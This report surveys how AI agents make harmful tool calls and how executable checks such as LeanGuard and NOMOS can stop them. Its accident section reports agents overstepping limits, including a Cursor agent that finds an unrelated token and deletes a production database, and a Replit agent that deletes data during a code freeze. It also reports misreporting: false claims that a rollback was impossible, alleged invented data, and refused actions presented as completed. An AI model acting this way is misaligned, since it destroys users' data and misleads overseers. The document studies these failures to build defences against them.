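Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Tool Use via FISSION-GRPO*, trained small models on their own mistakes. When a model makes a faulty tool call during training, a second model writes a realistic error message, and the first model then makes several attempts to recover from that point. This raised Qwen3-8B's overall accuracy on a multi-turn tool-use benchmark from 42.75% to 46.75% and its error recovery rate by 5.7 points. The method also helped on τ-bench, which uses different tools.

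The simulated error messages are more helpful than many real ones. The model that writes them has access to the correct call, so it can flag a well-formed call with the wrong content and give a hint, such as that a field expects the value "OPEN". The airline's cancel function has no access to the correct call, so an agent that has learned to correct itself after an error message would not get one for Dana's cancellation.

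### Benchmarks that use real software

Benchmarks that connect agents to real applications fall between a sandbox and a deployed agent. *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced Toolathlon, which has 108 tasks involving 32 applications and 604 tools. Some of the applications are live services, including Google Calendar and Notion. Others are real programs that the team runs on its own machines, such as the course software Canvas and the shop software WooCommerce.

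Toolathlon compromises by mixing live services with its own replacements. A realistic Gmail inbox would need hundreds of accounts to send the messages, and the testers would have to restore it before every run, so Toolathlon uses its own mail program. The right answer to some tasks, such as those involving train times, changes from day to day, so the scoring program looks up the current answer when it marks the run.

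In a typical task, the agent collects homework from emails, runs each student's program and enters the grades in Canvas. The best model in 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5, completed 38.6% of tasks in a single attempt and 20.4% in all three attempts. Newer models probably do better. The tasks are also longer and vaguer than those in τ-bench, so the low scores don't measure the gap between simulated and real tools.

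Li and colleagues found that about 15% to 35% of runs, depending on the model, included a tool result too long to handle normally, such as the full source of a web page or an entire database table. Most models did worse in those runs. A sandbox whose database returns only a few neat lines doesn't test this. Models that triggered more execution errors didn't succeed less often overall, perhaps because they learned how the tools worked from the error messages. But most models did worse in their runs with errors than in their runs without them.

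A test environment can use real software and still lack some features of a live service. Toolathlon runs each task in its own container so that runs don't interfere with one another. This makes the scores reliable, but it also means that no colleague edits a record while the agent is working. There are also no real customers, and nobody loses money when the agent makes a mistake.

Li and colleagues place other benchmarks on the same scale from simulated to real. τ-bench is at the simulated end. AppWorld imitates several everyday apps in detail, and LiveMCPBench and MCPMark use tools built for real applications. An airline choosing among them should check which live conditions each one keeps, because a benchmark can use real software and still reset everything between runs.

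### Pairs of simulated and live results

The human studies by Zhou, Sun and colleagues and by Seshadri and colleagues are valuable because they change only the customer. The tool benchmarks don't make the equivalent comparison, in which one agent does the same tasks with a simulated service and with the live service it imitates. The fault-injection tests run only in simulators, and Toolathlon has no simulated counterpart. Sigdel and Baral say that evidence from simulators should complement tests on live systems.

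Vending-Bench and Anthropic's Project Vend allow a looser comparison between simulated and real settings. In Vending-Bench, an agent manages a simulated vending-machine business, while in Project Vend, a Claude model ran a small shop in Anthropic's office. The tasks are similar, but the customers, suppliers, stock and tools all differ, so if an agent made a profit in one and a loss in the other, nobody could tell which difference was responsible.

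An airline could make a proper comparison without risking anyone's booking. It could record the delays, errors and outside edits in its live services over a month, then build a second sandbox that reproduces them at the same rates. The same agent would handle the same requests in the plain sandbox and the realistic one. Only the tools' behaviour would differ, so any increase in wrong write calls would be due to that difference. A small live trial, with a person approving each write call, could then check whether the agent makes the same errors with the real services as in the realistic sandbox.

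## Accidents and records from live deployments

Agents have accidentally damaged live systems, and a few of the people affected have published enough detail to trace how an early wrong assumption led to the harmful call. These accidents involve coding agents, which run commands on a developer's computer or cloud account, so their write calls delete files and databases rather than cancel bookings.

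### A folder that didn't exist

In July 2025 a product manager, Anuraag Gupta, was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. He asked it to rename a folder and move the contents into a new subfolder, according to WinBuzzer's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025). The agent couldn't rename the folder it was working in, so it suggested creating a new folder and moving the files there. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked.

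On Windows, moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist renames the file instead. With three files and a missing folder called "archive", the sequence would go like this:

| Command | What the agent expects | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Move file A to "archive" | A is in the folder | A becomes a file named "archive" |
| Move file B to "archive" | A and B are in the folder | B takes the same name and overwrites A |
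| Move file C to "archive" | all three are in the folder | C overwrites B, and only C is left |

Gupta blamed the failure on the agent never following its write call with a read call to confirm the result. Listing the new folder before the first move would have shown that it was missing. In the runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the agent that built a website in the wrong directory made much the same mistake, but it only added files, while Gupta's agent overwrote existing ones.

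Nearly all of this account comes from Gupta. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* dates the loss to 21 July 2025 and links to his bug report and a "purported" record of the full session. Neither it nor WinBuzzer reports any confirmation from Google. If the session record is genuine, it is better evidence than exists for most accidents, because it should include what each command returned.

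### PocketOS: one call from a staging task

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use for reservations and payments. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, had been working in staging, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes.

Both companies involved have published accounts. Crane, the founder of PocketOS, wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. Abdelwahab wrote *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* for Railway, which hosted the database on a storage volume, a kind of virtual disk.

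| Link in the chain | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent meets a credential mismatch in a routine staging task | Crane |
| It assumes that deleting a volume will fix the problem and affect only staging | the agent's later explanation, quoted by Crane |
| It finds an access token in an unrelated file | Crane; Abdelwahab confirms that the token was on the user's machine |
| The token can delete production volumes | both |
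| One call deletes the production volume | both, with the same command |
| The backups disappear too | Crane; according to Abdelwahab, they looked unavailable |

Crane had created the token to manage web domains, and he writes that he didn't know it could delete a volume. He complains that Railway doesn't offer tokens with limited permissions, whereas Abdelwahab lists tokens restricted to a workspace, a project or an environment. Abdelwahab concedes, however, that Railway's setup process made the broadest kind the easiest to create.

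A token restricted to staging would have stopped the call, but one restricted to production might not have, because Abdelwahab describes limits on where ordinary tokens work, not on which operations they allow. If Crane needed to manage production domains, he needed a token that could edit domains but not delete volumes.

Railway's dashboard already delayed this kind of deletion for 48 hours so that a person could undo it. The API that the agent used made the deletion immediately, and Crane says the whole incident took nine seconds. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API.

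Reports give different dates for the accident. Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25, 2026", but that day was a Saturday. Crane says it happened on a Friday, the day after a Railway announcement on 23 April, which makes the date 24 April.

Crane first restored a three-month-old backup and spent Saturday helping rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while their customers arrived to collect cars. On 27 April he posted that Railway, which keeps separate off-site copies in case of disasters, had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware. An account based only on his first post would therefore wrongly describe the loss as permanent.

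The agent apparently assumed, wrongly, that the test and live systems were separate. Developers can make the same mistake. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that tests it had believed to be isolated had reached real organisations.

### DataTalks.Club: the right command with the wrong file

On 26 February 2026, the engineer Alexey Grigorev was moving a website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS, with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. He used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and keeps a "state file" listing everything it manages. The same Terraform setup also ran the course platform of DataTalks.Club, which held two and a half years of students' work. Grigorev (2026), in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*, reconstructs what happened:

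1. His new computer didn't have the state file, so Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as missing and started to create it again.
2. He noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the process, but some duplicates already existed.
3. The agent began deleting the duplicates with AWS's own commands. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder, including its state file, to the new computer for comparison.
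4. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which he didn't notice.
5. The agent wrote that it would switch to Terraform's destroy command, on the grounds that Terraform had created the resources.
6. The command deleted the production infrastructure, including the database and its automatic snapshots.

The reasoning in step 5 made sense for the duplicates, but after step 4 Terraform was using a file that listed the real course platform, so the same command had a different effect.

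Grigorev saw the agent's explanation, found it logical and let the command run. He was judging the explanation rather than the list of things the command would delete. Terraform normally displays that list and waits for approval, but Grigorev's timeline describes an "auto-approve" command, which skips the wait.

Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, traces the accident to the setup mistake on the new laptop. That was the earliest fault, but Grigorev had largely contained it by the time the agent replaced the state file. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, he had also earlier overruled the agent's advice to keep the new site's infrastructure separate, which increased the damage.

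AWS support told Grigorev that the database and all its snapshots were gone, then found a copy that he couldn't see in his AWS account. AWS restored the database about a day after the deletion, including one table with 1,943,200 rows. These details come from Grigorev's own description of the incident. Nolan's article includes a comment from him but does not include a second log.

### Replit: deletion during a freeze

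In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was building an application with the coding service Replit. On 18 July he posted that Replit's agent had deleted his production database during a code freeze, when it wasn't supposed to change anything. LatestLY reproduces his posts.

Two days later, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed in a post quoted by NDTV that an agent working in development had deleted production data, and he promised an investigation. He also acknowledged the complaints about the freeze, according to Fortune (2025). Lemkin's other allegations, including that the agent invented data to hide bugs, rest on his own account. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reported even the deletion as Lemkin's claim.

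Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* attributes the loss to a database push command, which typically changes a database's structure to match a program's code. None of these reports establishes what the agent had wrongly concluded before it ran the command, so the original error is unknown.

The agent then told Lemkin that rolling the database back to an earlier version was impossible. Hackaday reported that everything was lost. Lemkin later found that the rollback did work. If he had believed the agent, this second error would have made the loss permanent.

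### Where each chain could have broken

| Accident | Permission | Check | Undo or backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | little help, since the task required moving files | list the new folder before moving anything | copy the files first |
| PocketOS | a token that can edit domains but not delete volumes | look up which environment uses the volume | the dashboard's 48-hour delay |
| DataTalks.Club | no right to run the destroy command | compare the deletion list with the list of duplicates | backups outside Terraform's control |
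| Replit | no access to production from development | require approval for every change during the freeze | the rollback, which worked |

The checks in the third column would have exposed or blocked a mistake before it caused harm, but someone had to know what to check. Permissions and backups don't require anyone to predict what the agent will get wrong. Replit began separating development from production databases after the accident, and Grigorev now runs every Terraform command himself.

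These judgments were made in hindsight, and nobody re-ran the accidents with the missing safeguard in place. A restricted token might not have prevented the accident at PocketOS, for example, because the agent went looking for credentials outside its task and might have used a more powerful token if one had been on the same machine.

### Why a confession isn't a record of causes

After three of these accidents, the agent wrote what people called a confession. Crane's agent wrote that it had guessed instead of verifying and had violated every principle in its instructions. Gemini CLI's output referred to its own "gross incompetence". Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and, when asked, rated the damage 95 out of 100, as Tom's Hardware reported.

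A language model produces an explanation like this the way it produces any other text, by continuing its context. After an accident, the context contains the commands, their results, the rules in the agent's instructions and a question from an upset user. An apology that goes through the rules one by one is a likely continuation, whether or not it describes what led to the tool call. The model can't look up the reason afterwards, because the ordinary log records its messages and tool calls but not the computation that selected them.

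Parts of a confession can still be true, and some can be checked. Crane's agent wrote that it hadn't read Railway's documentation, which could be verified from a log of its read calls. It also wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging, which is plausible and fits the task, but no log of calls can confirm it. Crane gives the confession too much weight by presenting it as the agent "on the record", since Replit's agent asserted just as readily, and wrongly, that a rollback was impossible.

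A researcher can test how much a confession depends on memory of the decision by giving the log of the run to a different model, presenting the calls as that model's own, and asking for an explanation. If the second model writes much the same confession, the first confession is not evidence that the first model had special knowledge of its decision. To find the actual cause, a researcher would need to replay the run in a sandbox, for instance with the token removed in some runs and the volume clearly labelled as production in others.

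Logs kept outside the agent are more useful. *[Windows] Agent Shell*, a bug report on Cursor's user forum, describes an agent that tried to delete one temporary folder but instead deleted files across the whole drive. The user cites the file system's journal, which recorded about 210,000 deletions in roughly 40 seconds. The user blames a backslash before a closing quotation mark for changing how Windows read the command. Anyone can test that explanation by running the command on a disposable machine. If the explanation is right, the agent chose the correct folder but wrote the command incorrectly.

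### Why accident reports can't give a rate

Public reports show that a chain of errors can happen, but they can't be used to calculate an accident rate because they give neither the total number of accidents nor the number of runs. Four destroyed databases in a year would be alarming in a thousand comparable runs, but much less so in a hundred million.

Publicly reported accidents also aren't typical. A missing database is obvious within minutes, and the people in these cases worked in technology and wrote publicly about their losses. Dana's forbidden refund would probably never appear in a report, because she was satisfied and the airline's system recorded a normal transaction. Public reports therefore miss many of the errors that matter most in customer service, those in which a correctly formatted tool call does the wrong thing and nobody notices.

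Even when a company investigates, the agent's role can remain in dispute. Nolan describes a series of outages at Amazon in early 2026. Internal documents seen by CNBC and the *Financial Times* originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor, but CNBC reported that the reference later disappeared. Amazon said that only one incident involved AI and that the cause was a user error, which its systems had allowed to spread too far. Both descriptions could be accurate if an engineer gave an AI tool too much access and the tool then made a bad change. The maintainers of an incident database would have to decide whether to count such a case as an AI accident.

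Interviews can reveal problems that companies don't publish. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) used 30- to 90-minute interviews with teams that had deployed agents. The interviews covered 11 topics, including evaluation, deployment problems and operating limits. The researchers reported the answers anonymously and only in aggregate, which probably makes people more candid but prevents outsiders from checking their accounts against logs. Interviewers covered later topics only as time allowed, so a team that gave no answer on one of them may still have had problems in that area.

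A company can get a better estimate from its own records. The airline could have staff check a random sample of 1,000 of its agent's completed cancellations against the fare rules. If they found three wrongful cancellations, the estimated rate would be 0.3%, with a 95% interval from about 0.06% to 0.9%. Staff would catch cases like Dana's in the sample even if nobody had complained.

### What agents do in ordinary use

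Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some of the missing information about ordinary runs. The company sampled 998,481 tool calls made through its public API and had Claude classify them. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and 0.8% appeared irreversible.

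The last figure amounts to about 8,000 calls in the sample. It is a share of calls, not of runs. If irreversible calls were spread evenly, a run of 50 calls would have about a one-in-three chance of containing at least one. But they are probably concentrated in certain kinds of work, so most runs may contain none and a few may contain many. The figure also includes correct actions, such as sending an email the user wanted sent, so it isn't an error rate.

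It is also hard to tell from a tool call whether the action can be undone. At Railway, a deletion could be undone if it was made from the dashboard, but not if it was made through the API. Gupta's agent lost files by moving them, which is normally easy to reverse. A classifier that sees the call and some surrounding text, but not the service's settings, could easily misjudge whether either action is reversible.

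The figures for safeguards and human involvement need similar caution. A safeguard somewhere in the system may not apply to the harmful call. Grigorev was following his agent's work, so his run would presumably have counted as involving a person. Human involvement was also less common on complex tasks, at 67% of calls on the most complex and 87% on the simplest.

Anthropic also acknowledges that the data cover only its own models, in late 2025 and early 2026, that software engineering accounts for nearly half of the calls, and that some of the actions may have been simulated. Because the company analysed the calls one at a time, it couldn't reconstruct the sequences they belonged to or measure how often an early error led to a later harmful call.

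Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as users shifting from approving each action to watching and stepping in when needed.

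That kind of supervision suits mistakes that develop slowly, but it offers little protection against a single call that deletes a database in nine seconds. Grigorev used it successfully when he saw Terraform creating too many resources, though it had already created some by then.

The agent can also stop by itself. In Anthropic's sample of completed Claude Code turns, 12% of the stops were to ask for missing credentials or access, and 11% were to get approval before acting. In the PocketOS task, the agent should have stopped to ask for credentials or access when the credentials didn't match. The percentages don't measure how often an agent should have stopped but didn't.

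## Trials of executable checks on tool calls

A person watching an agent may be too slow to stop a harmful call, but a program can inspect every call before it runs. An executable check of this kind works in four steps:

1. The harness holds the agent's proposed call instead of running it.
2. The check reads the facts it needs from the company's own records, including a log of what has happened so far.
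3. It applies fixed rules to the call, the facts and the log.
4. It lets the harness run the tool or refuses the call, ideally with a reason that the agent can act on.

The check doesn't treat the agent's own statements as facts. It would still look up the fare no matter how often Dana's agent wrote that her ticket was refundable.

### LeanGuard's admission rule

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, wrote such a check in Lean 4, a programming language in which people can also prove mathematical statements about their programs. A LeanGuard policy has three kinds of rule. A permit makes a type of action available to the agent, a requirement states something that must be true, and a prohibition rules an action out. LeanGuard decides as follows:

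allow ⇔ (p₁ ∨ p₂ ∨ …) ∧ (r₁ ∧ r₂ ∧ …) ∧ (¬f₁ ∧ ¬f₂ ∧ …) ∧ no evaluation error

The symbols ∨, ∧ and ¬ mean "or", "and" and "not". LeanGuard allows a call if at least one permit p holds, every applicable requirement r holds, no prohibition f applies, and the program evaluates all of these without an error.

Here is the rule applied to the call that cancels Dana's reservation, next to the same call for a customer with a flexible ticket:

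| Part of the rule | Content | Dana's Saver ticket | Flexible ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | the agent may use the cancel function | holds | holds |
| Requirement | the booking belongs to the identified customer | holds | holds |
| Requirement | the agent has read this booking | holds | holds |
| Requirement | the customer confirmed this exact cancellation | holds | holds |
| Prohibition | a Saver ticket booked more than 24 hours ago | applies | does not apply |
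| Errors | a fact is missing or malformed | none | none |
| Decision | | refuse | allow |

LeanGuard looks up the fare itself, so the prohibition stops the call even though the agent skipped the fare check. LeanGuard checks only tool calls, so it can't stop the agent from offering Dana a refund in a message. Dana would keep her seat, but the agent would have to take back the offer.

If the fare field is blank, LeanGuard treats it as an error and refuses the call, which engineers call failing closed. A program that only checked whether the field contained "Saver" would find no match and skip the prohibition.

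Sankar and colleagues proved that, for every policy and every history, the program allows a call only if the call satisfies a separate mathematical definition of the policy. Lean checks the proofs once, when someone builds the policy, so they don't slow down individual calls. The proofs rule out mistakes in the program's logic, but the people who wrote the policy could still have chosen the wrong rules.

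### Conditions on the past

Many rules depend on earlier events as well as the current state. LeanGuard has three operators for them:

- PREVIOUS means that something was true at the last relevant event, for example that the latest event on this booking was a read.
- ONCE means that a matching event happened at some earlier point, such as a confirmation.
- SINCE means that a condition has held without a break from some earlier event, for example that the customer has stayed logged in since proving her identity.

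A policy's author can limit each operator to a period of time, or to events about one customer, conversation or booking. This matters in Omar's case, because he agreed to cancel his Rome flight but the agent tries to cancel his Oslo flight. "ONCE, the customer confirmed" is true if the operator covers the whole conversation, but false if it covers only events about the Oslo booking.

LeanGuard ties each confirmation record to a single action, its exact arguments, the details the customer saw and the relevant state of the database at the time. The agent can use each record only once. If a fee rises from €90 to €120 after the customer agrees to it, the confirmation is no longer valid, provided the record includes the fee.

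LeanGuard also records each admitted call before running it. If no result comes back, the record stays and the agent can't repeat a single-use action. This prevents double payments when refunds time out, but staff still have to find the customers who weren't paid.

### LeanGuard on τ²-bench

Sankar and colleagues derived 45 rules from the parts of τ²-bench's retail, airline and telecom policies that a check on tool calls can enforce. A language model drafted the rules and people corrected them. Five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, each attempted 278 tasks under three conditions: no check, a check that refused calls without explanation, and a check whose refusals included the broken rule and a hint. Each condition had 1,390 runs.

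Without the check, the agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed the database, spread over 28 runs. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers found these calls by replaying the runs and couldn't establish afterwards whether the customer had consented. With the check, no forbidden call ran. This zero follows from the design, since the same rules define a forbidden call and decide which calls run. The trial is more informative about the cost:

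| Task success | No check | Bare refusals | Refusals with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 73.9% | 65.3% | 66.0% |
| Airline | 68.8% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| Telecom | 73.3% | 73.0% | 75.8% |
| All tasks | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |

The overall drop with bare refusals is statistically significant (p = 0.007), while the smaller drop with reasons is not (p = 0.21). But in retail, the drop with reasons was 7.9 points, which is hard to attribute to chance with 570 runs per condition. A retail rule that allows only one modification per order may have contributed. It is stricter than the benchmark's own policy, and 158 of the stopped calls broke it.

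The check with reasons reduced the number of successful runs by about 25, while a forbidden change went through in at least 28 unguarded runs. An airline would probably accept that trade, because its staff can finish the incomplete requests but may be unable to reverse the forbidden changes.

Across the two conditions with the check, LeanGuard stopped 1,702 calls. Some appear in more than one row here:

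| Reason for stopping | Calls | Common example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing authority | 572 | a write that the customer hadn't confirmed |
| Invalid call | 551 | a telecom agent tries to operate the customer's phone |
| Wrong order | 411 | the agent acts before identifying the customer |
| Forbidden by policy | 313 | an airline cancellation that the rules don't allow |
| Wrong state | 157 | a return for an order that hasn't been delivered |
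| Fault in the link to the benchmark | 72 | a mismatch in the precision of a price |

Most of the 1,702 stopped calls would have done no damage. In the unguarded runs, for instance, the replay found 312 invalid calls, none of which changed anything. The total also includes every time an agent repeated a refused call. The 33 forbidden changes are therefore a better measure of the potential harm than the number of stops.

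Giving agents reasons for refusals raised the share of refused actions that they later carried out properly from 5.5% to 9.1%. The share is low partly because agents were right not to retry some actions. Of the 1,613 refusals based on policy, 153 concerned actions that the policy never allows, and another 191 concerned actions the agent had already taken.

Lean can also search for a permitted call close to the refused one. It found one for 88 of the 252 refusals caused by wrong arguments, most often a call that sent a refund to the original payment method. Sankar and colleagues ran this search after the trial, so the agents never received the suggestions.

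### When the agent may not write at all

The same team tested a much stricter setting on DTap, a benchmark that is mainly for studying attacks but also includes ordinary tasks. The agents could read the customer's own records and public data but had no permission to change anything. Success on the ordinary tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%.

The loss in task success depended on what the tasks required. In telecom, where tasks rarely need a write, success barely changed, from 75.1% to 75.3%. In travel it fell from 66.6% to zero, because booking a trip requires a write. About half of the lost cases came from the medical tasks, where the check blocked patient registration and therefore most of the later steps. Without the medical tasks, success fell from 60.2% to 24.3%.

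If an airline blocked all writes, it would prevent Dana's cancellation but also every legitimate one. Blocking writes makes sense for an agent that only answers questions, or for part of a conversation, such as before the customer has proved her identity.

### Requirements that exist only in the conversation

Some checks examine only a call's arguments. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) estimate in *POLICYGUARD* that such checks can't test about two thirds of the requirements in τ²-bench's airline domain. These requirements concern events in the conversation, such as whether the agent offered insurance and got an answer, or whether the customer agreed after seeing a full summary. A call to cancel K7Q2M has the same arguments whether Dana said yes, said no or hadn't replied.

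Their experiments compared ToolGuard, which checks arguments with generated Python code, with PolicyGuard, in which a language model reads the whole conversation before each write call. The table gives pass^4 on the 50 airline tasks:

| Agent | No check | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.60 |

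ToolGuard made Claude less reliable by refusing legitimate writes. Of the 26 tasks that require a write, Claude completed 13 in all four attempts without a check and 5 with ToolGuard. Kang and colleagues also removed the conversation from the input to a simpler version of PolicyGuard. That version then approved no writes in any of the 104 runs that needed one.

PolicyGuard is itself a learned judge and can make the same kinds of mistakes as other learned judges. Its results show that a program needs a record of the customer's confirmation to enforce a confirmation rule, not that programs can't enforce such rules. LeanGuard's design gets this record by asking the customer to confirm on a separate screen that the company controls.

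In the τ²-bench trial, however, a language model simulated that screen from the dialogue, and it sometimes recorded the approval wrongly, for example by leaving out the customer's spending limit. LeanGuard then let through calls that its rules allowed but the customer hadn't approved. A real button showing the booking and the amount would remove this source of error, although customers could still press it without reading.

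### Turning a written policy into rules

Writing 45 rules by hand takes time, and a company has to repeat the work whenever its policy changes. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) automates most of this work. A language model reads the policy five times and proposes rules built from a fixed list of conditions. A program repairs or rejects proposals that can't work and keeps the rules that appear in most of the readings.

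The airline domain had 79 proposals, 29 of them with a structural defect, and ended up with 10 rules. The retail domain had 53 proposals, 7 of them defective, and ended up with 5 rules. One retail instruction was to authenticate the user at the start of the conversation. The model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two that perform authentication. No user could then have been authenticated, so the program exempted those two tools.

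A rule can also run without errors and still be wrong. Yu and colleagues look for such rules by testing them on old runs that succeeded without a check. The telecom policy says to make sure that a bill is overdue before asking for payment, but the model wrote a rule that prohibited payment requests while a bill was overdue. The test showed that this rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in successful runs.

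The replay flags a rule only if it would have refused at least 90% of the calls to a tool in successful runs. No airline or retail rule reached that level, but one would have refused five of six calls (83.3%), mainly because each write requires a new confirmation from the customer. Six calls are too few to estimate the rate well, and the refusals were not necessarily mistakes, because τ²-bench can pass a run in which the agent made two changes after one confirmation. A developer should read those five conversations before enabling the rule.

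Yu and colleagues then tested the compiled rules on an agent based on Gemma-4-26B. They counted violations using separate, handwritten rules, so their count was not circular in the way that LeanGuard's count of zero violations was.

| | Airline, no check | Airline, NOMOS | Retail, no check | Retail, NOMOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write calls | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Write calls that broke a rule | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
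| pass^1 | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |

The airline baseline depends heavily on how strictly one reads the confirmation rule. If a single yes can cover several changes that the agent announced together, 36.8% of the unguarded writes broke a rule.

The airline results should also be read cautiously because the agent made only a third as many writes with NOMOS. Kang and colleagues count 24 of the 50 tasks as ones where the agent should refuse, so an agent that never wrote anything could score up to 48%. With NOMOS, an agent based on Llama-3.3-70B made 28 writes in 250 runs and scored 46.8%, up from 22.8%. The check clearly stopped it from breaking rules, but its score is no higher than an agent could get by changing nothing.

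The retail results are better evidence because the agent stayed almost as active while its violations fell from 188 to 40, and the small drop in success could be due to chance.

### Showing progress or enforcing it

An agent that loses its place might only need an accurate record of what it has done. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, tested this with simulated projects of 44 turns. The user asked for steps out of order, changed the plan midway and mentioned finished steps again. The researchers varied how the record of progress reached the agent and counted a project as successful only if the agent made no mistake in it. These are the success rates of Qwen3-235B on projects with ten steps:

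| What the agent gets | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| An accurate checklist | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| An instruction each turn, such as "already done" | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| The instruction, and a check that refuses wrong actions | 0.98 | 0.95 |

In one run, the agent repeated a step after writing that the checklist marked it as done, so accurate information was not enough to prevent that model's mistake. With reasoning, the gaps narrowed, and the difference between the bottom two rows was no longer statistically significant.

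On τ²-bench's airline tasks, a check of the same kind raised Qwen3-235B's pass^1 from 0.39 to 0.54 and lowered the share of runs with a wrongful write from 54% to 35%. It made no difference to the smaller Qwen3.6-35B, which rarely attempted such writes.

None of the writes that ran with the check in place broke one of its rules, so the remaining 35% were presumably writes that the rules allow but the task didn't call for. For example, if both of Omar's tickets are flexible and a rule requires only that the fare allow cancellation, his agent could cancel Oslo instead of Rome and the call would pass. An airline that counted only rule violations would miss this error.

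Zhang, Kweon and Han also found that agents can miss a refusal. When the check reported refusals only on the next turn, the agent's replies presented 70 of 86 refused actions as completed. When the check reported them in the same turn, the replies did this for none of 89. Reporting a refusal late can therefore leave the database protected but the customer with a false confirmation.

### Calls that can miss their target silently

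Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, separates clean failures, where a bad action produces an error or doesn't take effect, from silent failures, where it takes effect in the wrong place without an error. His main example is editing code. An agent might write "replace lines 40 to 52" after someone has added a line higher up. The edit then overwrites the wrong lines and reports success.

One study tested 640 edits to 224 Python files. After the code shifted by one line, edits by line number silently corrupted 99.1% of the files. Edits that quoted the exact code to be replaced never did so, because a quotation that no longer matches produces an error. A check that rejected any edit without a clear match allowed one silent failure in 8,320 trials, but it carried out only 51% of single edits to altered files, compared with 98% for looser matching.

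In a second test, on 9,930 shell commands, a check caught 95.8% of invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10% of valid ones. All the false alarms came from real options that the check had failed to find in the tools' help pages. The errors in both tests were artificial, so the rates don't show how often agents make such mistakes.

Althoubi states that his checks establish whether an action can run as written, not whether it is the right action. The call to cancel K7Q2M would pass, since the function and the reservation both exist. The lesson about quoting still applies to services. A reservation number identifies a booking as a line number identifies code, without showing what the agent believes is there. Suppose the cancel function also required the fare type and refund amount. Dana's agent would have had to write "refundable, €240", and the airline's system could have compared this with her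 Saver ticket and returned an error.

### Checks on the finished result

A check can also run after the agent has finished, as a benchmark's scoring program does. In *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent writes such a program for each task from the task description and the initial data, without access to a solution. For τ²-bench, the program receives the messages and copies of the database from before and after the run. If the agent claims to have cancelled a booking that the database still lists as active, the program relies on the database.

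The team compared these programs' verdicts with τ²-bench's official ones on 166 outcomes, after removing tasks whose official scoring proved faulty. Agreement was 0.787 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.726 for the best of seven ordinary coding agents using the same model. The programs erred mostly by rejecting correct work. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, they accepted only 45% of the reference solutions.

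In a live service, a check like this runs too late to prevent a write. It could still alert the airline that a booking needs compensation before Dana arrives at the airport, but staff would have to look through many false alarms.

### Conditions of the guarantee

LeanGuard's proof supports the claim that an agent cannot cause a change that the policy denies, but Sankar and colleagues attach conditions. The guarantee covers only formalised rules, every consequential call must pass through the check, and the facts that the check reads must match the real state of the service.

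Most of the retail violations that NOMOS did not stop came from missing rules. Of the 40 remaining violations, 21 broke one of two clauses that the compiled rules left out, one about where refunds may go and one about exchanging an item for itself. Another 14 involved confirmation, mainly because the compiled rule didn't cover the tool for changing a customer's address. Proving that the program follows its rules would not have revealed any of these gaps.

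Calls that bypass the check are a greater danger for coding agents than for an airline agent with a dozen or so tools. A check attached to a list of approved tools would probably not have covered the PocketOS agent's direct call to Railway's API. A check on the shell would have covered it but might not have determined its effect. LeanGuard refuses commands whose effect it can't determine, and on DTap general shell commands made up 2,728 of the 5,792 calls it stopped for this reason. An agent whose job consists of running such commands could hardly work under that rule.

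The safest place for a check is in the service itself, where a rule such as Railway's 48-hour delay applies no matter which program sends the request.

### Stale and incomplete readings

None of these trials involved a live service. In τ²-bench, the check reads the same database that the tool is about to change, and nobody else edits it between the check and the change, so the condition that the check uses correct facts is easy to meet.

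Zhang, Kweon and Han tested what happens when it fails. They corrupted the check's record of progress at random, for example by marking unfinished steps as done or deleting prerequisites:

| Expected corruptions per project | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 0.98 |
| About 0.8 | 0.72 |
| About 1.9 | 0.41 |
| About 6.5 | 0.06 |

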